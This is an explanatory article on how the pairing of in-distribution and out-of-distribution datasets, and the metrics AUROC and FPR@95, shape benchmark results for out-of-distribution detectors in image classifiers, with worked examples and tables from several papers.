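# How the choice of dataset pair affects benchmarks of uncertainty methods for out-of-distribution detection

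## What does a test of OOD detection measure?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. It is needed because a standard image classifier assigns every image to one of its classes, whatever the image shows, and often with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. In a clinic, a classifier could likewise confidently misdiagnose a skin condition that was absent from its training data.

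A detector is meant to catch such inputs by giving each input a number that measures how unsure the model is. A method that produces this number is an uncertainty quantifier. To test one, researchers need inputs that they know are OOD, which they usually take from a second dataset. They train the model on the first dataset, which supplies the in-distribution (ID) data. Together they form a dataset pair, written with the ID dataset first, as in "CIFAR-10 vs SVHN". The survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showing how to reuse existing datasets in this way.

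Reusing datasets takes little work, but the result depends on both the method and the pair. A detector that easily tells photographs of animals from photographs of house numbers (a far-OOD pair) may do much worse when the second dataset also contains animals (a near-OOD pair). Most published comparisons of uncertainty methods use only a few pairs, so the choice of pair can affect which methods appear to perform well.

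Eight datasets recur in this literature:

- MNIST: greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- FashionMNIST: greyscale images of clothing and other fashion products, in the same format as MNIST.
- CIFAR-10: small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-100: the same number of small photographs, from the same parent collection as CIFAR-10, in 100 classes.
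- SVHN: cropped photographs of the digits on house number plates.
- Textures: close-up images of surfaces and patterns.
- Tiny ImageNet: a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and small images.
- ImageNet-1k: about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

### One test from start to finish

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sets out a widely used benchmark protocol that can be applied to CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, for example. Zhang and colleagues train a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, for 100 passes through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which include none of the house numbers shown in SVHN. The trained network classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They repeat the training three times because two runs of the same recipe can give somewhat different detection results.

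The researchers next choose an uncertainty score, which is the part of the test that varies between methods. They run the network on 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on the SVHN images, and record one score per image. They reserve the remaining 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a separate set of OOD images to tune any settings the score has. Several earlier papers tuned those settings on the same images they tested on, which makes the results look better than they should.

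Each image now has a score and a label for the dataset it came from, and the test then measures how well the score predicts the label. It doesn't consider whether the network named the right class. A bird that the network confidently classifies as an airplane counts as a success for the detector, because the bird is ID and its score is low. Error detection is a related but different problem, and Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the two separately.

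### Where the uncertainty score comes from

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With three classes, logits of 4, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The largest, 0.936, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. A low MSP suggests an OOD input, so one minus the MSP serves as an uncertainty score.

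Entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest. For class probabilities p(c) it is

H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

with the sum running over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when every class is equally likely. With three classes and natural logarithms the maximum is about 1.10.

High entropy can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9, and more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and it shrinks when the training set grows to cover the input. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that matters for OOD detection. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch et al., 2021) points out that aleatoric uncertainty has no meaning for an OOD input. For example, a house number has no correct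 CIFAR-10 label, so it makes no sense to ask how ambiguous it is between "cat" and "dog".

They also found that the softmax entropy of a single network is unreliable on OOD inputs, because networks trained on the same data can give the same OOD image low, high or intermediate entropy. With several networks, this variation is useful, since their disagreement is a sign that the training data did not determine the answer.

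Suppose there are M networks, and network m gives class probabilities p_m. Write p̄ for the average of the M probability vectors. Then

predictive entropy = H(p̄),

mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m).

Predictive entropy measures total uncertainty. The second line subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual networks, which represents the aleatoric part, and the remainder measures how much the networks disagree.

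Suppose that, in a three-class problem, one network outputs (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and another outputs (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). Each is confident, with an entropy of 0.394. Their average is (0.475, 0.475, 0.05), which has an entropy of 0.857, so the mutual information is 0.857 − 0.394 = 0.463. If both networks instead output (0.475, 0.475, 0.05), the predictive entropy is still 0.857, but the mutual information is zero. Mutual information therefore separates disagreement between confident networks from uncertainty that both networks share, which predictive entropy does not do. However, mutual information is also close to zero when every network makes the same confident mistake.

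The uncertainty quantifiers that researchers compare fall mostly into four families.

- A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights in place of one fixed setting, and its prediction is an average over networks sampled from that distribution. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, drew 500 samples for each score.
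- A deep ensemble consists of several ordinary networks, trained from different random starts, whose predictions the user averages.
- Distance-based scores measure how far an input lies from the training data inside the network's internal representation, for instance the distance to the k-th nearest training example.
- Logit-based scores work on the logits directly, for instance by taking the largest one or by combining all of them into a single "energy".

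Softmax discards some of the information in the logits. Adding 3 to each logit in the example above raises the largest from 4 to 7 but does not change the probabilities. Many distance-based and logit-based scores are also post-hoc detectors, meaning that they need only a trained classifier. The extra networks in a BNN or an ensemble require more computation.

### AUROC and FPR@95

Researchers most often summarise how well the scores separate ID from OOD inputs with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detector's hit rate against its false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ID input, with ties counting half, so scores assigned at random give 50% on average. If three ID images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and three OOD images score 0.4, 0.7 and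 0.9, the OOD image scores higher in eight of the nine possible ID-OOD pairs, and the AUROC is 89%.

AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for papers, but a working system needs one to accept or reject each input. FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, describes performance at one such threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs.

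The two measures can give very different impressions of the same change, and an idealised case makes the relation exact. Let ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let OOD scores follow the same distribution shifted upwards by d. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score is then normal with mean d and variance 2. The probability that it exceeds zero is

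AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For FPR@95, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs sits at 1.645, and an OOD input slips through when its score falls below that:

FPR@95 = Φ(1.645 − d).

| Separation d | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 | 76% | 74% |
| 1.47 | 85% | 57% |
| 2 | 92% | 36% |
| 2.5 | 96% | 20% |
| 3.29 | 99% | 5% |

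A moderate fall in AUROC can accompany a large rise in missed OOD inputs. Between the last row and the row for d = 1.47, the AUROC falls from 99% to 85%, but the number of misses per 10,000 OOD inputs rises more than elevenfold, from 500 to about 5,700. An AUROC of 85% still counts as "good" on a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel offered in a footnote and themselves called debatable.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. AUROC is the share of correctly ordered pairs, so near the top of the scale a small drop means a large relative increase in errors. Here, the share of wrongly ordered pairs rises from 1% to 15%. The rest of the explanation is that the two measures make different comparisons. AUROC compares an OOD input with a random ID input, which typically has a low score that is easy to exceed. To be detected at the 95% threshold, an OOD input has to score higher than 95% of the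 ID data, including blurred and oddly posed images that are hard for the network. An OOD distribution centred at 1.47 has a mean clearly above the average ID score but below the threshold of 1.645, so more than half of its inputs are missed.

Real scores are not normal, so the two-normals formula needs checking against measured results. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reports results for ODIN, a refinement of MSP that rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input, on a CIFAR-10 network. ODIN's AUROC was 99.11% against Tiny ImageNet, 97.89% against the scene dataset LSUN and 89.90% against SVHN. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it missed 4.30%, 11.40% and 50.92% of the OOD images, respectively. From the AUROCs alone, the formula predicts 4.4%, 11.0% and 43.7%, which is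 very close for the first two datasets and too low for the third. The real data still show a large rise in misses for a modest drop in AUROC. ODIN's AUROC was about nine points lower on SVHN than on Tiny ImageNet, and it missed nearly twelve times the share of OOD images.

FPR@95 and AUROC do not agree closely enough for one to substitute for the other. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), on CIFAR-10 vs Textures, the energy score had a better FPR@95 than the softmax score (52.79% against 59.28%) but a worse AUROC (85.22% against 88.50%).

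A high AUROC doesn't rule out confident failures. In the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) trained a network on MNIST and scored MNIST vs FashionMNIST by entropy, using dropout (randomly switching off units) to get several predictions per image. The AUROC was 0.97, on a pair that few people would call difficult. Yet some clothing images received very low entropy, and some badly formed digits received high entropy.

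Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are in practice. If the excellent detector with d = 3.29 receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD, it flags 95 of the OOD inputs and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 ID inputs, so about five in six of its alarms are false.

AUROC also doesn't show how sensitive a detector's results are to the threshold, since it depends only on the order of the scores. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated detectors with identical, perfect AUROC, some with a wide gap between ID and OOD scores and some with almost none. They also object to evaluating each dataset pair separately, sometimes with its own threshold, because a deployed system has to use one threshold for all inputs. When they set the ODIN threshold using CIFAR-100 as a validation set, ODIN missed 17.00% of SVHN images instead of 50.92%, but it rejected 19.56% of CIFAR-10 images instead of 5%.

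### Which class counts as positive

The meaning of "false positive" depends on which class is called positive, and papers on OOD detection differ on this. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, treats ID as positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. The definition of FPR@95 above uses this convention, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026).

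*Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models* (2025) does the reverse. It treats OOD as positive, so FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Zhang and colleagues and Raina and Schmah also treat OOD as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, mixes the two conventions. It calls OOD positive but sets the threshold where the detector correctly identifies 95% of ID data. Taken literally, the false positive rate would then always be 5%, so the reported figure is presumably the share of OOD inputs missed. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers that never state their convention.

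Swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves AUROC unchanged, because the same pairs stay in the right order. FPR@95 also stays the same in the two-normals example, but only because the two curves are mirror images of each other. Suppose instead that the OOD scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, with the ID scores as before. The AUROC is 91%. Accepting 95% of ID inputs means missing 25% of OOD inputs, whereas catching 95% of OOD inputs means rejecting 61% of ID inputs. Either 25% or 61% could appear in a table as "FPR@95" for the same detector and data.

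The ID-positive version has a practical advantage because its threshold depends only on ID data, which a system's developers already have. The threshold therefore stays fixed when the OOD dataset changes. In the OOD-positive version, the threshold must be reset for each new OOD dataset, which requires examples of the inputs that a deployed system has not yet received.

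## What makes an OOD dataset similar to the training data?

An OOD dataset can resemble the training data in what its images show or in how they look. A semantic shift changes what the images show, such as from a dog on a lawn to a similar-looking wolf on a lawn. A covariate shift changes their appearance but not their class, such as from a photograph of a dog to a pencil sketch of one. Most dataset pairs combine the two. SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in content, but also in framing, colour and background, so a high AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN could be due to any of these differences.

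The task determines which features of an image count as semantic. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2019) gives the example of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. This scene is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should still label the bed as a bed. Research on image classifiers mostly treats the class of the main object as the semantic content and everything else as appearance.

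### Shifted, near and far

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, crossed the two kinds of similarity to get four categories:

| | Same classes as the training data | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Looks similar | In-distribution | Near-OOD |
| Looks different | Shifted | Far-OOD |

One criticism of earlier papers is that they used "near" and "far" to indicate how difficult a dataset pair was, without a measure of nearness that was independent of the model. Another is that the usual pairs were close to saturated. A pretrained Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, reached an AUROC of about 96% on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 and over 99.5% on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN.

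Instead of looking for better datasets, they generated images for the near-OOD and shifted categories, which required a number for each kind of similarity. For visual distance they used LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which agrees well with human judgements. It passes two images through a pretrained network and compares the activations layer by layer:

LPIPS(x₁, x₂) = Σ (1/(HₗWₗ)) ‖fₗ(x₁) − fₗ(x₂)‖²,

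with the sum running over the layers l. Here fₗ(x) is the activation of layer l, and Hₗ and Wₗ are its height and width.

They measured semantic distance by the mutual information of an ensemble trained on the ID data. The mutual information should be low for images of the ID classes and high for anything else. On the CIFAR datasets, the ensemble had six networks with different architectures.

Both numbers then went into the training of a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. For near-OOD images, the generator minimises

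generator loss + λₚ · LPIPS − λₛ · mutual information,

where the two λ weights set the strength of each term. The generator therefore has to produce images that look like the training data but split the ensemble. For shifted images, a second generator transforms real training images, and the signs of the two added terms are reversed. Mukhoti and colleagues also filtered the near-OOD images. For CIFAR-10 they kept those with mutual information between 0.2 and 0.6, since images below that range may show ID classes and images above it are too dissimilar to count as near.

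The near-OOD images made from ImageNet contain oddly arranged patches of the original class and no recognisable object. On CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues checked the results with a second ensemble, whose predictions broadly matched the original labels on the shifted images but were mostly wrong on the near-OOD images. The near-OOD set was slightly closer to the CIFAR-10 training images than CIFAR-100 is, and much closer than SVHN, as measured by FID, a standard distance between image collections.

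Detectors did worse on the generated images. With softmax entropy as the score, four Vision Transformers had AUROCs of 85% to 91% on ImageNet-O, a conventional OOD set for ImageNet, and 77% to 85% on the generated near-OOD set. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 81% on SVHN and 79% on CIFAR-10, but only 56% on the generated images, not far above chance.

The models ranked in broadly the same order on generated and conventional data, so Mukhoti and colleagues infer that one might not need a separate OOD dataset. This also limits the value of the harder images, because lowering every score without reordering the methods doesn't change which method a user should pick. However, the ImageNet comparison is a weak test of whether the ranking holds, since it covers only four variants of one architecture.

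The filter may also make the images easier for some methods to detect than for others. It discards images on which every network makes the same mistake, because their mutual information is too low. Those images would be the hardest for an ensemble-based detector to identify as OOD.

The shifted images still have a correct label, so Mukhoti and colleagues used them to test calibration instead of detection. The Vision Transformers' expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 2% to 4% on ordinary ImageNet images and 23% to 29% on the shifted ones.

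### Holding out classes of one dataset

Splitting a dataset by class gives near-OOD data made of real photographs. Ahmed and Courville recommend this as the default test for object recognition. On CIFAR-10, it means training ten classifiers, each on nine of the classes, and testing whether each one flags images of the class left out of its training data.

Drawing the ID and OOD images from the same collection is meant to hold constant what Ahmed and Courville call dataset bias. Every dataset has quirks that come from how its creators collected and selected the images, and a detector that separates CIFAR-10 from another dataset may only be responding to those quirks. Images from the same collection share sources, processing and selection rules, so they differ mostly in class. The control is imperfect because classes tend to come with typical backgrounds, such as water behind ships, and removing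 a class also removes some scenery. Ahmed and Courville say only that the design holds these factors constant "to a significantly greater extent".

They measured detection by average precision, which is the share of flagged images that are really OOD, averaged over thresholds. Unlike AUROC, it takes account of how rare OOD images are. Each held-out class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so a random detector would score about 10%. MSP averaged 35%, but the classes varied widely:

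| Held-out CIFAR-10 class | Average precision of MSP |
|---|---|
| Deer | 49% |
| Airplane | 43% |
| Cat | 38% |
| Truck | 27% |
| Dog | 25% |
| Automobile | 14% |

Detection is barely above chance when automobiles are held out, presumably because trucks stay in the training set and the network classifies automobiles as trucks. Detection was easier when trucks were held out and automobiles kept, so the difficulty of a pair of classes depends on which one is held out.

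Ahmed and Courville also built finer-grained tests from ImageNet, in which the network learns all but one kind of spider, fungus, snake, car or hound. The spider and fungus tests both have six classes and a chance level of 16.7%, but MSP scored 21% on spiders and 43% on fungi. Tests with the same design and number of classes can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues accept that held-out classes suit the study of near-OOD detection but object that splitting a dataset leaves few ID and few OOD classes, which makes the test less representative of real applications. The choice of held-out class also affects the classifier. Of the ten nine-class networks trained on CIFAR-10, the one trained without cats had the highest accuracy (97.05%), probably because cats are easy to confuse with dogs. Comparing results across held-out classes therefore also means comparing slightly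 different ID tasks.

### Confusion log probability

If classes within one dataset vary this much, we can learn little about how similar two datasets are from their names. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed measuring the similarity instead. They considered two existing measures inadequate. One compares the number of classes in training and testing, which doesn't account for what the classes look like. The other compares images pixel by pixel, which can only identify nearly identical images.

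Their measure, the confusion log probability (CLP), asks how often a classifier that knows the OOD classes still mistakes OOD images for ID ones. They merge the two datasets and train five ResNet-34 networks on all the classes together, so that for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each network has 110 classes to choose from. They then run the networks on OOD test images. Write c_k(x) for the probability of class k on image x, averaged over the five networks. For a set D of OOD test images,

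CLP(D) = log( (1/|D|) Σ_{x∈D} Σ_{k∈ID} c_k(x) ).

The inner sum is the total probability that the ensemble gives to ID classes, and the outer sum averages it over the images. If three OOD images receive ID probabilities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.01, the average is 0.11 and its natural logarithm is −2.2. Because the averaging comes before the logarithm, the one confusable image, at 0.30, largely determines the result.

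A CLP close to zero means near-OOD, and a very negative one means far-OOD. Winkens and colleagues calculated CLP separately for each OOD class and reported the lowest and highest values for three dataset pairs. The third column below gives these values as probabilities, assuming a natural logarithm.

| Pair | CLP of the OOD classes | Probability given to ID classes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 1.1% to 7.4% | near |
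| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 0.06% to 45% | near and far |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | −12.1 to −7.6 | 0.0006% to 0.05% | far |

CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 is the standard example of a near-OOD pair, but the CIFAR-100 classes cover most of the CLP scale. The most distant CIFAR-100 class is about as far from CIFAR-10 as the closest SVHN digit. CLP is −1.93 for leopards, which resemble the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, and −5.34 for oak trees, which resemble none of its classes.

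A single AUROC doesn't show this spread. The CIFAR-100 test set has equally many images of each class, so the AUROC for the whole pair is the average of the 100 class-level AUROCs. A detector that scored 95% on 90 of the classes and 50%, which is chance, on the other ten would score 90.5% overall. In practice, the baseline detector that Winkens and colleagues tested did worse than chance on leopards. They improved it with contrastive training, in which a network learns to place altered copies of one image close together and different images far apart. The gain was largest, at 18 points of AUROC, for images with a CLP between −5 and 0.

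The table also shows that CLP changes when the two datasets swap roles. Every CIFAR-10 class resembles at least one class in CIFAR-100, but many CIFAR-100 classes resemble none in CIFAR-10. A larger set of ID classes also adds terms to the inner sum, which gives the ensemble more ways to misclassify an image.

CLP doesn't use the score of any detector under test, so researchers can calculate it first and then check whether near pairs are harder. However, it needs labelled training images of the OOD classes, and its values depend on the five networks. It also measures confusability under favourable conditions. If networks trained on labelled pickup trucks still confuse them with trucks, a detector that has never seen a pickup truck is unlikely to tell them apart. Pickup trucks were among the worst errors remaining after contrastive training.

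### How OpenOOD groups its datasets

Most papers use ready-made groups instead of calculating a similarity for each pair. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, defined near-OOD datasets as having only a semantic shift from the ID data and far-OOD datasets as also having an obvious covariate shift. MNIST vs FashionMNIST is a near-OOD pair under this definition because both datasets have a similar plain background. Valdenegro-Toro's result showed that it is nevertheless an easy pair, so near-OOD pairs in this sense are not necessarily difficult.

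Zhang and colleagues revised the groups for OpenOOD v1.5:

| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1k, and a 200-class subset of it | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Places365 contains photographs of scenes. SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 categories from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1k. NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected images. iNaturalist consists of wildlife photographs, and OpenImage-O comes from a general photo collection.

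The OOD datasets for CIFAR are grouped by image content. The near-OOD datasets show specific objects, as CIFAR-10 does, and the far-OOD datasets show digits, textures or scenes. Zhang and colleagues also wanted little covariate shift in the near-OOD groups, so each of these groups includes a dataset from the same source as the ID data.

For ImageNet, they instead sorted the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them, because they found it hard to say which were semantically close to 1,000 diverse ID classes. They then cite the large AUROC gap between the two groups as a sign that the groups differ in difficulty. This is circular, because sorting datasets by score guarantees a gap in scores whatever the images show. The lower scores on the near-OOD group therefore can't count as evidence that similarity to the training data makes detection difficult.

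The ImageNet groups are still useful. A detector that wasn't used in the sorting could in principle do better on the near group, so if new detectors keep doing worse on the same datasets, that is evidence that those datasets are hard for more than the detectors used in the sorting. But the groups can't show why. The datasets' classes may be semantically close to ImageNet's, their photographs may look like ImageNet's, or some of their images may contain ID objects. The CIFAR benchmarks group datasets by content, so their results can contradict the claim that near datasets are harder. This happened for MSP with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, where the AUROC was 80% on the near group and 78% on the far group.

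OpenOOD v1.5 also covers the shifted category. In its "full-spectrum" tests, Zhang and colleagues add corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the ImageNet classes to the ID test set. The detector should accept these images because their classes haven't changed: a blurry photo of a dog still shows a dog. Ahmed and Courville also hold that a system should be robust to changes of camera or compression and flag only changes of meaning.

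Since the criteria differ, so do the labels. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, surveyed detectors built on models that learn from paired images and text. They describe a grouping by semantic similarity that puts iNaturalist and OpenImage-O in the near group, where Zhang and colleagues have them in the far group. With ImageNet-1k as the ID dataset, the three classifications are:

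| OOD dataset | Yang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | near | far | near |
| OpenImage-O | near | far | near |
| SSB-hard, NINCO | not used | near | near |
| Species, ImageNet-O | near | not used | near |
| Textures | far | far | far |
| MNIST, SVHN | far | not used | far |

The "near" label in the first column is partly an inference, because Yang and colleagues explicitly name the far group and leave the other four datasets out of it. Both placements of iNaturalist are reasonable, since its photographs of plants and animals are closer in meaning to ImageNet than textures or digits are, but detectors still distinguish them from ImageNet fairly easily.

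The difference affects comparisons of "near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet" across papers. On a ResNet-50, a detector based on the nearest training examples beat MSP by more than 11 points with the 2022 near group but lost by about 5 with the v1.5 near group. Other parts of the protocol also changed between the versions, so the change in the group's membership may not explain the whole reversal, but the two versions' near-OOD AUROCs clearly don't measure the same thing.

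### Grading by degree of shift

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that any sharp line between ID and OOD data runs into the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains of sand one can remove from a heap before it stops being a heap. For example, ImageNet-1k has a class "African elephant", but a test set may count "African bush elephant" as OOD. The paper therefore measures how far each image has shifted from the ID data, separately for semantic and covariate shift. Its benchmark is called IS-OOD, for "incremental shift".

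The measure relies on CLIP, a model trained on image-text pairs to convert images and captions into vectors in a shared space. A CLIP vector mixes content and style. Long and colleagues' method, LAID (Language Aligned Image feature Decomposition), rotates the space with a learned matrix W so that the first half of the rotated vector carries the content and the second half the style.

They train W on text alone, because it is easy to change the subject of a caption while keeping its style, or the reverse. Take the captions "a photo of a dog", "a sketch of a dog" and "a photo of a car". In the semantic half, training pushes the first caption closer to the second than to the third, by at least a fixed margin. In the covariate half, it pushes the first closer to the third than to the second, again by a margin. Since CLIP places images close to matching captions, the same W should also work on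 images. The semantic shift of a test image is the distance between its semantic half and that of its tenth-nearest neighbour among the ID images. The covariate shift is measured the same way, using the covariate half.

To check the separation, Long and colleagues classified ImageNet images using each half of the vector alone. The semantic half reached 67.5% accuracy, against 70.1% for the full vector. The covariate half reached 7.3%, which they interpret as very little semantic information. But guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so the covariate half still contains some.

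They sorted 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images into eight levels of each shift, giving 64 subsets. They then tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k. The table shows the slope of AUROC, in points per level, for five of the detectors.

| Detector | Per level of semantic shift | Per level of covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | +6.6 | −2.2 |
| MSP | +5.6 | −2.0 |
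| ODIN | +5.3 | −0.5 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| RankFeat | +0.8 | +0.8 |

For most detectors, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest to the highest semantic level. This is better evidence than OpenOOD's ImageNet groups that semantic closeness makes detection harder, because the sorting didn't depend on how well the detectors performed. AUROC hardly changed for GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, or for RankFeat, which removes the dominant component of its internal features. Long and colleagues suspect that these two detectors rely on low-level features that CLIP doesn't capture.

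Covariate shift had a smaller effect than semantic shift. For most detectors, an OOD image in an unusual style was somewhat harder to detect than one in a familiar style. The slope for MSP amounts to a loss of about 14 points over the full range of covariate shift, which is much smaller than the semantic effect but not negligible.

ImageNet-21K contains few extreme styles, so Long and colleagues generated a second set of images with a text-to-image model, using 51 styles such as papercut and stained glass. On these images, AUROC rose with covariate shift instead of falling for several detectors. It rose by 1.7 points per level for KNN and by 2.9 for MDS, which measures distance from the centre of each class in the network's features. They argue that a moderate change of style makes the content harder to extract, while an extreme one is unusual enough to trigger the detector by itself. A detector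 can therefore score well on a visually distant dataset without detecting that the classes are new.

Most detectors had lower semantic slopes on the generated images, with MSP falling from 5.6 to 2.3 and KNN from 6.6 to 3.3. Long and colleagues attribute this to traces left by the generator, which may let a network separate synthetic from real images even when the content is close to the ID classes. The images that Mukhoti and colleagues generated may also contain such traces.

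The similarity measurements all rely on CLIP, which Long and colleagues assume was trained on enough data to measure every image fairly. They acknowledge that its alignment of text and images is imperfect. Measuring similarity by nearest-neighbour distance may also favour KNN, which uses the same kind of distance in a different feature space and had the steepest semantic slope.

Semantic and covariate shift are also hard to separate in real photographs. The ImageNet-21K subset with the lowest level of both has 472,201 images, while the one with the highest semantic and lowest covariate level has 898, and the one with the lowest semantic and highest covariate level has none. Long and colleagues left out subsets that were too small, so their average for a high semantic level draws on more unusual styles than their average for a low one.

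## How much do measured scores change with the dataset pair?

With the classifier and detector fixed, changing the OOD dataset can change the AUROC by more than 30 points. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k, the detector ViM has an AUROC of 97.97% on Textures and 65.54% on SSB-hard. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's internal features depart from the directions in which the training features vary most. When its threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD images, it also rejects 10.51% of ImageNet images if the OOD dataset is Textures and 80.41% if it is SSB-hard. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lists these OpenOOD v1.5 results by dataset, with OOD as the positive class.

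### Near and far groups in OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues mostly report averages over the near and far groups. The table gives AUROC in percent for six post-hoc detectors, with the near group first. ReAct caps unusually large activations inside the network, and ASH removes small activations and simplifies the rest. MDS is distance-based.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-1k, near / far |
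|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| KNN | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 75.0 / 81.7 | 72.1 / 92.7 |
| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| MDS | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 55.4 / 74.3 |

For ImageNet-1k, Zhang and colleagues sorted the out-of-distribution datasets by difficulty, and scores differ by 9 to 21 points between the near and far groups. For CIFAR-10, they sorted the datasets by content, and the difference is 2 to 6 points. For CIFAR-100, which group has the higher scores depends on the detector. MDS scores 11 points higher on the far group, while MSP scores slightly lower on it.

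Among the individual datasets behind the CIFAR-100 averages, MNIST is the hardest OOD dataset for MSP, at 76.1%, and Tiny ImageNet is the easiest, at 82.1%. Surprisingly, with MSP, networks trained on colour photographs of 100 kinds of object are worse at flagging grey handwritten digits than at flagging photographs of other objects. The MSP score is partly responsible, because ODIN reaches 83.8% on MNIST with the same networks.

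Group averages on ImageNet-1k also mask considerable differences between individual datasets. The next table shows the scores by dataset for the same ResNet-50 and includes FOLD, the new detector from Park and colleagues.

| Detector | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) | OpenImage-O (far) | Textures (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.1 | 80.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 | 82.4 |
| KNN | 62.6 | 79.6 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 97.1 |
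| ViM | 65.5 | 78.6 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 98.0 |
| ASH | 72.9 | 83.5 | 97.1 | 93.3 | 96.9 |
| MDS | 48.5 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 69.3 | 89.8 |
| FOLD | 74.0 | 82.8 | 92.0 | 90.0 | 89.9 |

Textures is the hardest far dataset for MSP and the easiest for KNN, ViM and MDS. KNN's five-point lead over MSP on the far group comes mainly from Textures, and KNN does worse than MSP on iNaturalist. MDS performs very poorly on every dataset except Textures, and is slightly worse than chance on SSB-hard. Without Textures in the far group, the three distance-aware detectors (KNN, ViM and MDS) would have looked much weaker.

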